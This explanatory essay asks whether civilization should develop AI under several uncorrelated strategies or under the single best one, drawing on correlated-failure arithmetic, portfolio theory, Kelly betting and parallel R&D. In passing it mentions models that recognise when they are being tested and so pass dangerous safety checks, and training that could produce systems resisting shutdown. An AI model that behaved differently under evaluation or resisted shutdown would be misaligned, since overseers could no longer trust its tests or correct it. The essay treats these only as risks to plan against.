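# Should civilization run several uncorrelated AI development strategies or back the single best one?

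## The choice between one strategy and several

Civilization could develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under the one strategy that looks best, or under several that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A strategy here includes the technical methods, the pace, who builds the systems and which rules the builders follow. For example, one strategy is a single government project that trains its models slowly, and another is a handful of companies racing under light regulation. Some researchers think the worst result could be an existential catastrophe, which by definition leaves no second attempt. If the worst result were a wasted research budget, the choice would be an ordinary management problem.

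An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, described four forms of it. Humanity might die out early, or stagnate permanently below the level of technology it could have reached. It might also reach that level in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach it successfully and ruin its prospects afterwards. Scholars still disagree about the exact definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to measure the loss against humanity's potential or against the value it could have expected. These measures can give different results. If a civilization has only a slim chance of a good future left and loses it, it loses a lot of potential but little expected value.

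Borderline outcomes matter when comparing strategies. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control while people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. A strategy that led to such a world would pass their test but could easily fail Bostrom's.

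A strategy makes some trajectories more likely than others, without guaranteeing any of them. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* defines a trajectory as the path that civilization takes over the entire period in which it could continue to exist, and distinguishes four types, including a lasting status quo, a catastrophe and a transformation by radical new technology. The expected outcome of a strategy is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a strategy with an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth 0 has an expected outcome of 80, even though neither future is worth 80.

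Bostrom used averages of this kind to show why small changes in risk could matter a great deal. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be about 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. This result assumes that value adds up across lives and that future lives count as much as present ones, both of which Bostrom presented as simplifications.

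### Two labs, each with a 20% risk

Suppose two labs are building advanced AI, and each has a 20% chance of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. The 20% is illustrative, though Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for all existential risks this century fairly typical, adding that they rely heavily on subjective judgment. The chance that both labs fail depends on each lab's risk and on the correlation between their failures. This correlation measures how much more often the two fail together than they would if their failures were independent, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together).

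If the two labs fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always fail together, it is 20%. For cases in between, where each lab fails with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), or 0.04 + 0.16*ρ* when *p* is 0.2.

| Correlation of failures | Both labs fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|
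| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The average number of failed labs is 0.4 in every row, so correlation changes only how often the failures coincide. As it drops from 1 to 0, the chance that both labs fail falls from 20% to 4%, while the chance that at least one fails rises from 20% to 36%. Whether lower correlation is better depends on how far the damage from one lab spreads and whether the other lab can contain it, and the example doesn't specify either.

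When several strategies, safety methods or models fail at once, they often do so because of one condition, called a common cause. For example, two labs that rely on the same safety test may both pass a dangerous model that can tell when someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

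The same arithmetic applies to safety methods within one lab, where the benefit of adding methods depends on whether the same things would make them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of ten cruder ones that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and a catastrophe requires all of them to fail, the risk is one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is ten times worse than relying on the one good technique.

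### Three levels of variety

Strategies can differ in the safety methods inside a lab, in the labs inside a country and in the rules across countries.

A lab can combine several methods for keeping a model safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for the answers that human raters prefer. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity and sometimes alter it. Safety engineers call layering protections defense in depth, and they often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai point out that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles, and that Google DeepMind invokes it against misuse.

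Cappelen and colleagues apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity's survival, with four layers of protection. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or a worldwide ban might. If extremely powerful systems are built anyway, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity survives if any one layer holds, so its odds depend on how reliable each layer is and on whether the layers fail independently.

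Labs within one country can differ in how fast they develop AI, how widely they release their models and what kind of system they are trying to build. Countries and groups of countries differ in their governance regimes, meaning the laws, agreements and enforcement under which they develop AI.

AI development can be varied at one level and nearly uniform at another. Model training is the clearest case, because rival companies build their models in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual stages: developers collect and clean data, pre-train a base model on it, refine that model in post-training, build it into a product, release it and keep updating it. Most of the leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. Dung and Mai give the predominant recipe as pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, then RLHF. Distillation, in which developers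 train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can make rival models even more alike, since the teacher may belong to another company. Five companies could therefore share one weakness, though researchers would need to measure how often real models fail in the same places.

The shared recipe also narrows the choice of safety methods. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF and interpretability methods are easy to add to it, whereas debate assumes that a model acquires its capabilities and its good behavior in the same process. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, departs further from the recipe. Its long-term plan calls for training from scratch, though still with neural networks. Dung and Mai add that an alternative can be worth having even if no lab uses it now. Another training method in reserve would help a great deal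 if today's training began to produce systems that resist shutdown.

AI development can be uniform at one level and varied at another. A single national project could use several very different safety methods, and one law can apply to a dozen dissimilar labs. Conversely, two countries with opposite laws can run the same downloaded model.

### The developers in December 2026

Only a few companies or public projects, called frontier labs, build the most capable models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real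 work?* (Hong, 2026) puts that model and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index. Other American developers are also active, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new models from Meta and SpaceXAI in July.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, assessed nine AI companies in the summer, according to La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026). Nine is therefore a rough count of the companies that matter for safety.

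China's leading models are some months behind, and many of them are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

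Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the capabilities index, found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also compared American and Chinese models, using data to about the end of 2025, and found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures cover different periods and sets of models, so they do not really conflict. All of them may understate the distance to the true frontier, because labs can have stronger models that they have not released.

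The gap may also grow. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the lag could reach nine months, and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has already gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

China has many more developers, however. Gul counts dozens, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and argues that for national competitiveness this leaves China with "no single point of failure". The argument applies only partly to safety, because a competitor can replace a company that fails but cannot undo the harm a dangerous system has done. Gul also cites the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Using those chips frees Meituan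 from relying on Nvidia, but does not by itself mean that the model learned differently from others or would fail under different conditions.

AI rules vary by jurisdiction, and most are limited. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI. Most such efforts are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

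### Who chooses, and for what purpose

Nobody chooses civilization's AI strategies as a whole, because they result from many decisions by people who mostly do not coordinate. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, since the whole world would have to agree to ban more capable systems even though each participant stands to benefit from them.

Some of those people have real influence, though. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's abilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities. Governments could also try to control the specialized chips on which developers train large models. Labs decide which safety methods to use and how fast to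 move, and funders decide which alternatives survive long enough to be tested. All of these people face a choice between encouraging wider use of the approach that looks best today and encouraging work on one that would fail under different conditions.

The choice depends on the goal, and people often confuse two goals. One is the best expected outcome, meaning the highest average over everything that might happen. The other is a guarantee that something survives, even if that lowers the average. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It belongs with the first goal because he derived it from expected losses. The second goal is closer to maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, which Bostrom distinguished from maxipok.

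Suppose the two labs were instead two settlements, each holding half of humanity's future and too far apart to harm each other. If each follows a strategy with a 20% risk of destroying it, 80% of that future survives on average, whatever the correlation. But the chance of losing both settlements is 20% if they always fail together and 4% if they fail independently. Someone who wants there to be survivors therefore has a reason to prefer independent strategies, while someone who cares only about the average does not.

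Now suppose that the only independent alternative is a worse strategy, with a 30% risk, and that one settlement adopts it. The average share that survives drops to 75%, but the chance of losing everything also drops, from 20% when the two settlements fail together to 6%. The switch is therefore worse for the first aim but better for the second. Ruling out total loss would require two strategies that never fail together.

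The settlements also differ from the real situation in that there are several of them, while humanity may have only one future. A surviving fraction is the share of trajectories, branches or separate settlements that avoid catastrophe, so the term is literal only if more than one of them exists. If humanity has a single future, "80% of trajectories survive" means that this future has an 80% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of not surviving.

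## What portfolio theory does and does not recommend

Investors face a choice much like that of the two settlements, between a higher average and a smaller chance of losing everything. Finance has a precise theory of this choice, and advocates of several AI strategies often borrow from it. Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952) begins by rejecting the rule that an investor should only maximize expected return. An investor who follows that rule never has a reason to prefer a mixture to the single security with the highest expected return. Markowitz argued that because diversifying is common and sensible, a good rule must also count variance as undesirable. Variance is the average squared distance between a return and its expected value.

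### How spreading a stake reduces variance

Suppose an investor divides a sum equally among *n* stakes. Each stake has the same expected return and variance *s*², and every pair of stakes has correlation *r*. The portfolio's expected return is the average of the stakes' expected returns, so it equals the expected return of a single stake.

The variance takes more work, because stakes can rise and fall together. Each stake makes up 1/*n* of the portfolio, so it contributes its own variance multiplied by 1/*n*². The *n* stakes together contribute *s*²/*n*. Each pair of different stakes also contributes a covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, or *rs*² here. Counting each pair in both orders gives *n*(*n* − 1) of these terms, again multiplied by 1/*n*². The total is

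*s*²/*n* + (*n* − 1)*rs*²/*n* = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The table shows how much of a single stake's variance remains after the investor diversifies.

| Correlation | 2 stakes | 5 stakes | 10 stakes | Unlimited stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

Adding stakes shrinks only the second part of the formula. The first part, *rs*², stays the same however many stakes there are. *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) calls this limit the "law of the average covariance". At a correlation of 0.5, going from two stakes to ten lowers the remaining variance from 75% to 55%. Keeping two stakes but making them independent lowers it further, to 50%. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less diversified than one of the same size that mixes railways, utilities,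 mines and manufacturers, because companies in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Ten labs that train their models in the same way may be poorly diversified for the same reason.

The formula applies when an investor can divide the stake among several assets, the returns add up, and the failure of one asset doesn't cause losses in the others. AI development only partly meets these conditions.

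Research money is easy to divide. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, gave $409 million in 2025 through 232 grants. A frontier training run is harder to divide, because ten runs with a tenth of the computing power each do not add up to one frontier model. Humanity's future is harder still to divide, because ten labs do not each hold a tenth of it the way ten companies might each hold a tenth of someone's savings.

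Returns on shares add up, so an investor who splits a fortune evenly between a company that doubles in value and one that collapses breaks even. But some goals are all-or-nothing. *Don't put all your eggs in one basket* describes someone who will lose their job unless all 50 eggs reach the cook. Suppose this person drops a large basket 10% of the time and each of five small baskets 3% of the time. The small baskets lose fewer eggs on average, but all five arrive safely only 86% of the time, against 90% for the large one, so the large basket is the better choice, contrary to the proverb.

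Losses on shares are also mostly confined to the company that fails. If a railway goes bankrupt, an investor's mining shares keep most of their value. But a dangerous AI system could harm people far beyond the lab that built it, including the staff and customers of more careful labs.

Markowitz also noted that, in practice, an investor needs reasonable estimates of returns and covariances. Investors can draw on decades of share prices for these. There is no record of existential catastrophes caused by AI, so any estimate of the correlation between two strategies' failures has to come from indirect evidence, such as how often two models make the same mistake.

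### Repeated bets and dormant seeds

A different argument for variety comes from gambling. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the fraction of wealth to stake on each bet in a long series. This fraction maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which also makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the stake is 2% of wealth.

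*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) illustrates the idea with a fair coin flip that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. On average, one round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so in the long run the gambler loses about 5% a round.

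Both figures are correct. After 100 rounds, the gamblers' average wealth is more than 130 times the starting sum, but the median gambler has about half a percent of what they started with, and only about 14% of gamblers are ahead. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few extremely lucky gamblers hold most of the wealth and pull up the average.

A gambler can avoid the long-run loss by staking less. Staking the Kelly fraction, which for this coin is a quarter of the gambler's wealth, turns the 5% loss into growth of about 0.6% a round. The gambler can also avoid the loss by dividing the whole sum equally among three independent coins in every round. The average gain is still 5%, but wealth now grows by about 1.6% a round in the long run. If the three coins always landed the same way, it would shrink by 5% as before. In repeated bets of this kind, low correlation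 improves long-run growth without changing the average gain.

Some desert plants use a similar strategy, which biologists call bet-hedging. Suppose a seed that sprouts in a wet year leaves four new seeds, a seed that sprouts in a dry year dies, and one year in ten is dry. If all the seeds sprout every year, the population multiplies by 3.6 on average, but the first dry year wipes it out, so its chance of lasting 50 years is about 0.5%. If half the seeds instead stay dormant and survive in the soil, the population multiplies by 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one. The average falls to 2.3, but the population survives dry years and more than doubles each year in the long run.

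These strategies work because the gains multiply from round to round. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) distinguishes this from repetition in which gains add up. Fluctuations that leave the average unchanged reduce long-run growth when gains multiply, but not when they add. A plant can also scatter its seeds over many patches with separate weather, which keeps each year's result close to the average, so the plant needs dormancy less. Financial institutions do something similar for investors, according to *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, which gives index funds as an example.

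A single event has neither many rounds nor many patches. Someone who tosses the coin once has an even chance of each result, with no long run in which the 5% loss could appear. If the event is also irreversible and affects everyone, there is no equivalent of the seeds in the soil.

The Kelly criterion also cannot rank options when every one of them risks total loss. It maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who follows it never stakes everything on a bet that could lose it all. But if every available AI strategy carries some risk of extinction, they all score minus infinity, and a strategy with a 5% risk ranks no higher than one with a 35% risk.

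Risk from AI might still come in rounds, for example if each new generation of models brought a fresh chance of catastrophe. With a 1% risk per generation, humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations, and with a 2% risk, a 36% chance. Repetition makes it more valuable to lower the risk in each generation, which is a reason to choose the safest strategy each time and to run several strategies only if doing so lowers that risk.

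### Does variance matter if the goal is to avoid catastrophe?

Some advocates of a broad portfolio of AI safety research compare it directly to a financial portfolio. They argue that if the whole field backs the option with the highest expected value and that option fails, the field fails. Critics reply that the comparison is mistaken because investors accept a lower average return in exchange for lower variance, while people who work on AI safety want the lowest probability of catastrophe, regardless of variance.

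The critics are right about variance. When there is one future, which either survives or does not, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.09, but raising the risk from 60% to 90% also lowers it, from 0.24 to 0.09, and certain extinction has a variance of zero. Markowitz's starting point also supports the critics, since an investor who cares only about the average return has no reason to diversify. Someone may still want to ensure that at least one of several futures survives, but that is a separate goal and needs its own defense.

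*Uncorrelated Bets* concludes that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, should value bets that are unlikely to fail together. The essay gives the example of a share that each year has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless. The share has a huge expected return, but someone who put everything into it every year would have only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century.

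One commenter objected that charitable returns do not compound as investment returns do, because a charity that prevents a death does not usually get money back to spend on preventing the next one. The commenter concluded that the movement should choose the bets with the highest expected value. The essay's defenders replied that a movement's reputation and its ability to attract talented people do compound. This is a good reason for a movement to avoid ruining itself, but a weaker reason to choose safety methods that fail independently, because preventing a catastrophe is the goal itself and not a source of capital for the next round.

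There are still good reasons for variety that are unrelated to variance, such as diminishing returns. Suppose a funder has $100 million for two lines of research. Spending *x* million dollars on the better one lowers the risk of catastrophe by √*x* tenths of a percentage point, and spending the same amount on the other has 80% of that effect. Putting everything into the better line lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, while putting $61 million into it and $39 million into the other lowers the risk by 1.28 points. Diversifying gives a better expected outcome even though one line is better than the other at every equal level of spending.

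Returns do not always diminish, however. A new field may need several researchers before any of them can make much progress, and a safety method may be useless until it is fully developed. If two methods each need $60 million to work at all, a funder who splits $100 million evenly between them gets nothing. It is hard to know how far safety research is from diminishing returns, but the field is small next to the industry it studies. *About me and Manifund* put spending on frontier AI in 2025 at roughly $100–500 billion, about a thousand times the amount spent on safety. A field this small could have many neglected opportunities, or too little money to finish several large projects at once.

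### Testing before committing

The other reason for variety is that people can learn which option is best before they commit to it. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied this problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The case also depends, he argued, on whether early development can substantially reduce the uncertainty.

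Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the air force can finish whichever design turns out better. This lowers the expected time to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88 million, because the air force often avoids having to finish a poor design. Further prototypes save more time but raise the total cost. If every month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

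Scherer points out that Nelson left out an alternative, in which the air force builds one prototype and starts another only if the first proves poor. Compared with testing in parallel, making up to three attempts in sequence lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but raises the expected time to 65.7 months. An AI developer with a close rival may not have time to test in sequence.

The atomic bomb project shows how uncertain it can be which approach is best. According to Scherer, American authorities at first supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each with an expected cost of about $100 million, and carried four into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but the authorities canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. They also supported two bomb designs until the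 end of the war.

Applying the same reasoning can lower the risk from AI. Suppose a developer has two safety methods, each equally likely to leave a 5% or a 35% risk of catastrophe. Choosing one without testing gives an average risk of 20%. If the two methods' risks are independent, there is a 25% chance that both leave a 35% risk and a 75% chance that at least one leaves a 5% risk. A developer who tests both perfectly and uses the better one faces an average risk of 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 35% = 12.5%.

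| What happens before the developer commits | Average risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No testing | 20% |
| Perfect tests, independent merits | 12.5% |
| Tests that are right 80% of the time, independent merits | 15.5% |
| Tests that are right half the time, independent merits | 20% |
| Tests that are right 30% of the time, independent merits | 23% |
| Perfect tests, identical merits | 20% |

Testing does not help if the two methods are always good or bad together, because switching between them changes nothing. It also does not help if the results are no guide to which method is better. Misleading tests can do harm, and tests might mislead if a bad method produces models that behave well only when tested. This is a practical concern because Bengio and colleagues reported that some models can recognize when they are being tested.

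In this simple example, testing one method is enough. The developer keeps it if it is good and otherwise switches to the second without testing it. The risk is 5% in the first case and 20% in the second, and each happens half the time, so the average is again 12.5%. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit from one good test and an alternative that is ready in time, without fully developing every method. More methods can lower the risk further. With three independent methods and perfect tests, the average falls to 8.75%.

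These benefits depend on testing being safe. If the tests themselves had more than about an 8.6% chance of causing the catastrophe, the developer with two methods would do better to choose one without testing. The benefits also depend on people acting on the results. Two labs that each test their own method and then use it regardless gain nothing from the comparison. The chance to learn before committing is therefore a strong argument for studying several methods, but a much weaker one for deploying several powerful systems at once, because it implies that everyone should use whichever method did best in the tests.

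Competition does not automatically produce the right amount of parallel research. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may duplicate too much. Scherer adds that parallel attempts are worth less if they are correlated, for example because one organization favors the same broad technical approach in all of them.

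Political events can also reveal which strategy is best. *Foundational beliefs* argues for a portfolio of AI strategies because nobody can predict, for example, whether the United States and Europe will remain allies. A treaty to pause AI development might be an excellent option in peacetime and impossible during a war between the United States and China. Preparing several plans is useful even if governments eventually carry out only one, provided they can still change course when they learn which political conditions they face.

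### Portfolios of safety research

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Krakovna applied these ideas to AI safety, recommending that different teams work under different assumptions so that at least some would be right. Teams could differ, for example, on how closely future AI would resemble current systems, or on whether developers should specify goals directly or let systems learn them from data. Krakovna thought a project was worth supporting if it covered a reasonable assumption that others neglected, and gave the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example.

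Krakovna's examples of learning from data included a system that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. Human feedback later became a usual part of training language models. This fits the argument for keeping options open, but one success that is easy to recognize in hindsight is weak evidence for the whole portfolio.

Cotton-Barratt (2017) proposed a portfolio based on when transformative AI might arrive: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in 25 to 60 years, or later. The community would estimate how likely each scenario is, how much its work could achieve in it, and how quickly the returns would diminish. Individuals would then look for gaps that suited their skills. Most projects would prepare for one main scenario without doing harm in the others. For example, a campaign announcing that AI would certainly arrive in five years might make sense if this were true, but if AI took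 25 years, people would ignore later warnings. The argument rests mainly on expected value and diminishing returns, so the objection about variance does not apply.

In *Manifund Essay Prize* (April 2026), Austin asked what systems could manage a "coming torrent of funding" from sources that include the OpenAI Foundation. Advocates of uncorrelated bets argue that as money becomes plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong projects to overlooking good ones that do not fit funders' usual criteria. They propose making many small grants to approaches with different assumptions, reviewing them after six to 12 months, and giving more money to those that show promise.

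Low correlation alone would not justify a grant, since a project with no chance of success is uncorrelated with everything. The proposal is attractive because of its review, which lets funders learn before they commit large sums. But a year may be too short to find out whether a safety method will work on far more capable models.

Some large organizations also say they want more variety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created for research on keeping AI under control. It said such research needs to "scale diversity". The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes OpenAI's call for independent teams to test different assumptions. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported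 in February that the fund had grown to more than £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely.

Most of the money comes from a few sources. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to donate about $1 billion in 2026, four times as much as the next largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation. Some funders have tried to spread the decisions among more people. For instance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each, from which they can approve grants quickly.

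But separate funds can share donors. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and he provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34 million. Both also gave to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its 15 evaluators may well disagree with Coefficient Giving about which research is promising, but a change in Moskovitz's priorities or wealth could reduce all three funds' budgets at once.

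## Average outcome or a guaranteed surviving fraction

A guaranteed surviving fraction requires several separate futures, because with one Earth and one history, a 50% risk of catastrophe does not mean that half of humanity survives. These futures could be settlements that cannot harm each other, civilizations elsewhere in the universe, or the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

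Settlements would be the clearest case, but humanity does not yet have one that could survive without Earth. It might eventually have a great many. *No easy eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a civilization from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. But if advanced AI arrives before the first independent settlement, a failure on Earth could prevent any from ever being founded. Settlers who left afterwards would probably take the same AI, and any hidden flaws in it, with them.

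Distant civilizations may already exist. According to *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, if space is infinite, an exact duplicate of any person should exist, on average, within 10 to the power of 10²⁹ meters. Schwitzgebel argues in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* that if particles keep moving forever, chance will eventually assemble a near-duplicate of the whole galaxy. AI strategies on Earth cannot make distant civilizations safer, but the existence of those civilizations may affect how much Earth's survival adds to the total.

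According to the many-worlds interpretation, which is controversial among physicists, a quantum measurement with two possible results produces both, each in its own branch, and people in one branch can never reach the other. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives to its result. A surviving fraction of one half therefore means that the surviving branches have half of the total weight. It cannot mean half the number of branches because the theory does not define that number, as Greaves explains in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*.

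### Splitting the timeline

Someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation could try to make the branches fail independently, as Nuño Sempere proposed in 2022 in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*. This means using quantum measurements to make decisions that are big enough to change the risk. Choosing the color of a house this way would produce different colors in different branches, but the same AI would threaten people in all of them. In Sempere's example, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could have used a quantum random number to decide whether to invest in OpenAI.

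Suppose each of two equally weighted branches has a 50% risk of extinction. If they always share the same fate, there is a 50% chance that at least one survives. If they are independent, there is only a 25% chance that neither survives, so the chance that at least one does is 75%. The average surviving fraction is 50% in both cases, and Sempere acknowledged that the split does not improve the odds for anyone inside a branch.

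Sempere also suggested adding quantum randomness indiscriminately, for example by supplying it to cryptocurrency contracts or to websites that generate random numbers. Some of these projects might need less than $10 million to start. Sempere pointed out that people often know which option is best, and in those cases choosing at random makes the average result worse. The proposal would also be useless if the many-worlds interpretation is wrong.

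One reply was that with so many branches, some will probably survive anyway. The two-branch calculation assumes that each branch's fate is fixed but unknown. If a catastrophe depends on later chance events, and those events are quantum, each branch will split further into some that survive and some that do not. The 75% figure fits better if survival depends on a technical fact, such as whether a certain training method produces safe systems. That fact might be the same in every branch, like the digits of pi. Splitting would then ensure that some branches used a different method.

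But nature may already make branches differ. When the body makes egg and sperm cells, it shuffles the parents' DNA, and small random movements of molecules probably affect the result. A commenter whom Sempere quotes expected this to produce different people in different branches, and noticeably different societies within a few hundred years at most. Branches that separated centuries ago may therefore already have different AI developers, or none. Defenders of the proposal answered that some catastrophes may be hard to avoid by luck. For instance, small accidents could in principle have prevented the industrial revolution, but such a history would be strange.

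Guaranteeing that some branches survive helps less than it seems to. If survival in strange, low-weight branches is enough, such branches probably exist without anyone's help. If it is not enough, the goal must be for a larger share to survive, and splitting branches among strategies does not increase the average share. Splitting can still help someone who is willing to give up some chance of saving every branch in order to be certain of saving a substantial share.

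Splitting also raises the chance that at least one branch is destroyed. In the example with two independent branches, that chance rises from 50% to 75%, as does the chance that at least one survives. Someone who thinks it good in itself that a civilization survives somewhere might also think it bad in itself that one dies somewhere. Sempere later added the note "No longer as excited" to the proposal and quoted the comments about the number of branches and the shuffling of DNA.

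### How much half a future is worth

Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how value grows with the surviving fraction, *f*. Suppose exactly one of two strategies works, with even odds, and value runs from 0 when nothing survives to 1 when everything does. Choosing one strategy everywhere makes *f* either 0 or 1, so the expected value is 0.5 however value grows in between. Splitting evenly makes *f* one half.

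| Value of a surviving fraction *f* | Choose one strategy | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| √*f* | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| *f* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *f*² | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The square root suits someone who thinks a second history adds less than the first. Two similar branches may both contain a first person on the moon and the same great paintings, and perhaps these matter less the second time. Someone who thinks the parts make each other more valuable would use the square instead. Settlements that exchange people and ideas might add to each other's value in this way, but branches cannot, because they never interact.

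A person who cares only that something survives would give splitting the maximum value of 1. But suppose this person also counts any catastrophe as an equal loss, scoring +1 if something survives and −1 if something dies. Choosing one strategy then gives +1 or −1 with even odds, which averages 0. Splitting guarantees both scores, which also add up to 0, so this person no longer has a reason to prefer it.

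Some philosophers of physics argue that a rational agent in a branching world must favor *f*. David Deutsch and David Wallace offered proofs that such an agent must rank actions by the sum of each branch's value multiplied by its weight. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace defends a principle called branching indifference, which says the agent should not care about splits that bring no rewards or punishments to anyone. Without this principle, a random number generator that nobody looked at could multiply the importance of a result a millionfold. *Ethics in Many Worlds* also points out that if every branch counted equally, an event would become more important the later it happened, because there would be more branches by then.

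These are good reasons to use weights, but they do not show that half the weight must have half the value. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that if all the branches are real, choosing between actions is like distributing goods among a group of people. It is reasonable to care about how evenly the goods are spread as well as their total. Price imagines a patient who loses a leg to a shark and accepts an operation to replace it. The surgeons turn out to copy the whole patient and take a leg from the copy, who wakes up with none. The patient might gladly accept a small risk of losing both legs, but be much less happy to gain a leg at the expense of someone who is certain to wake up without any.

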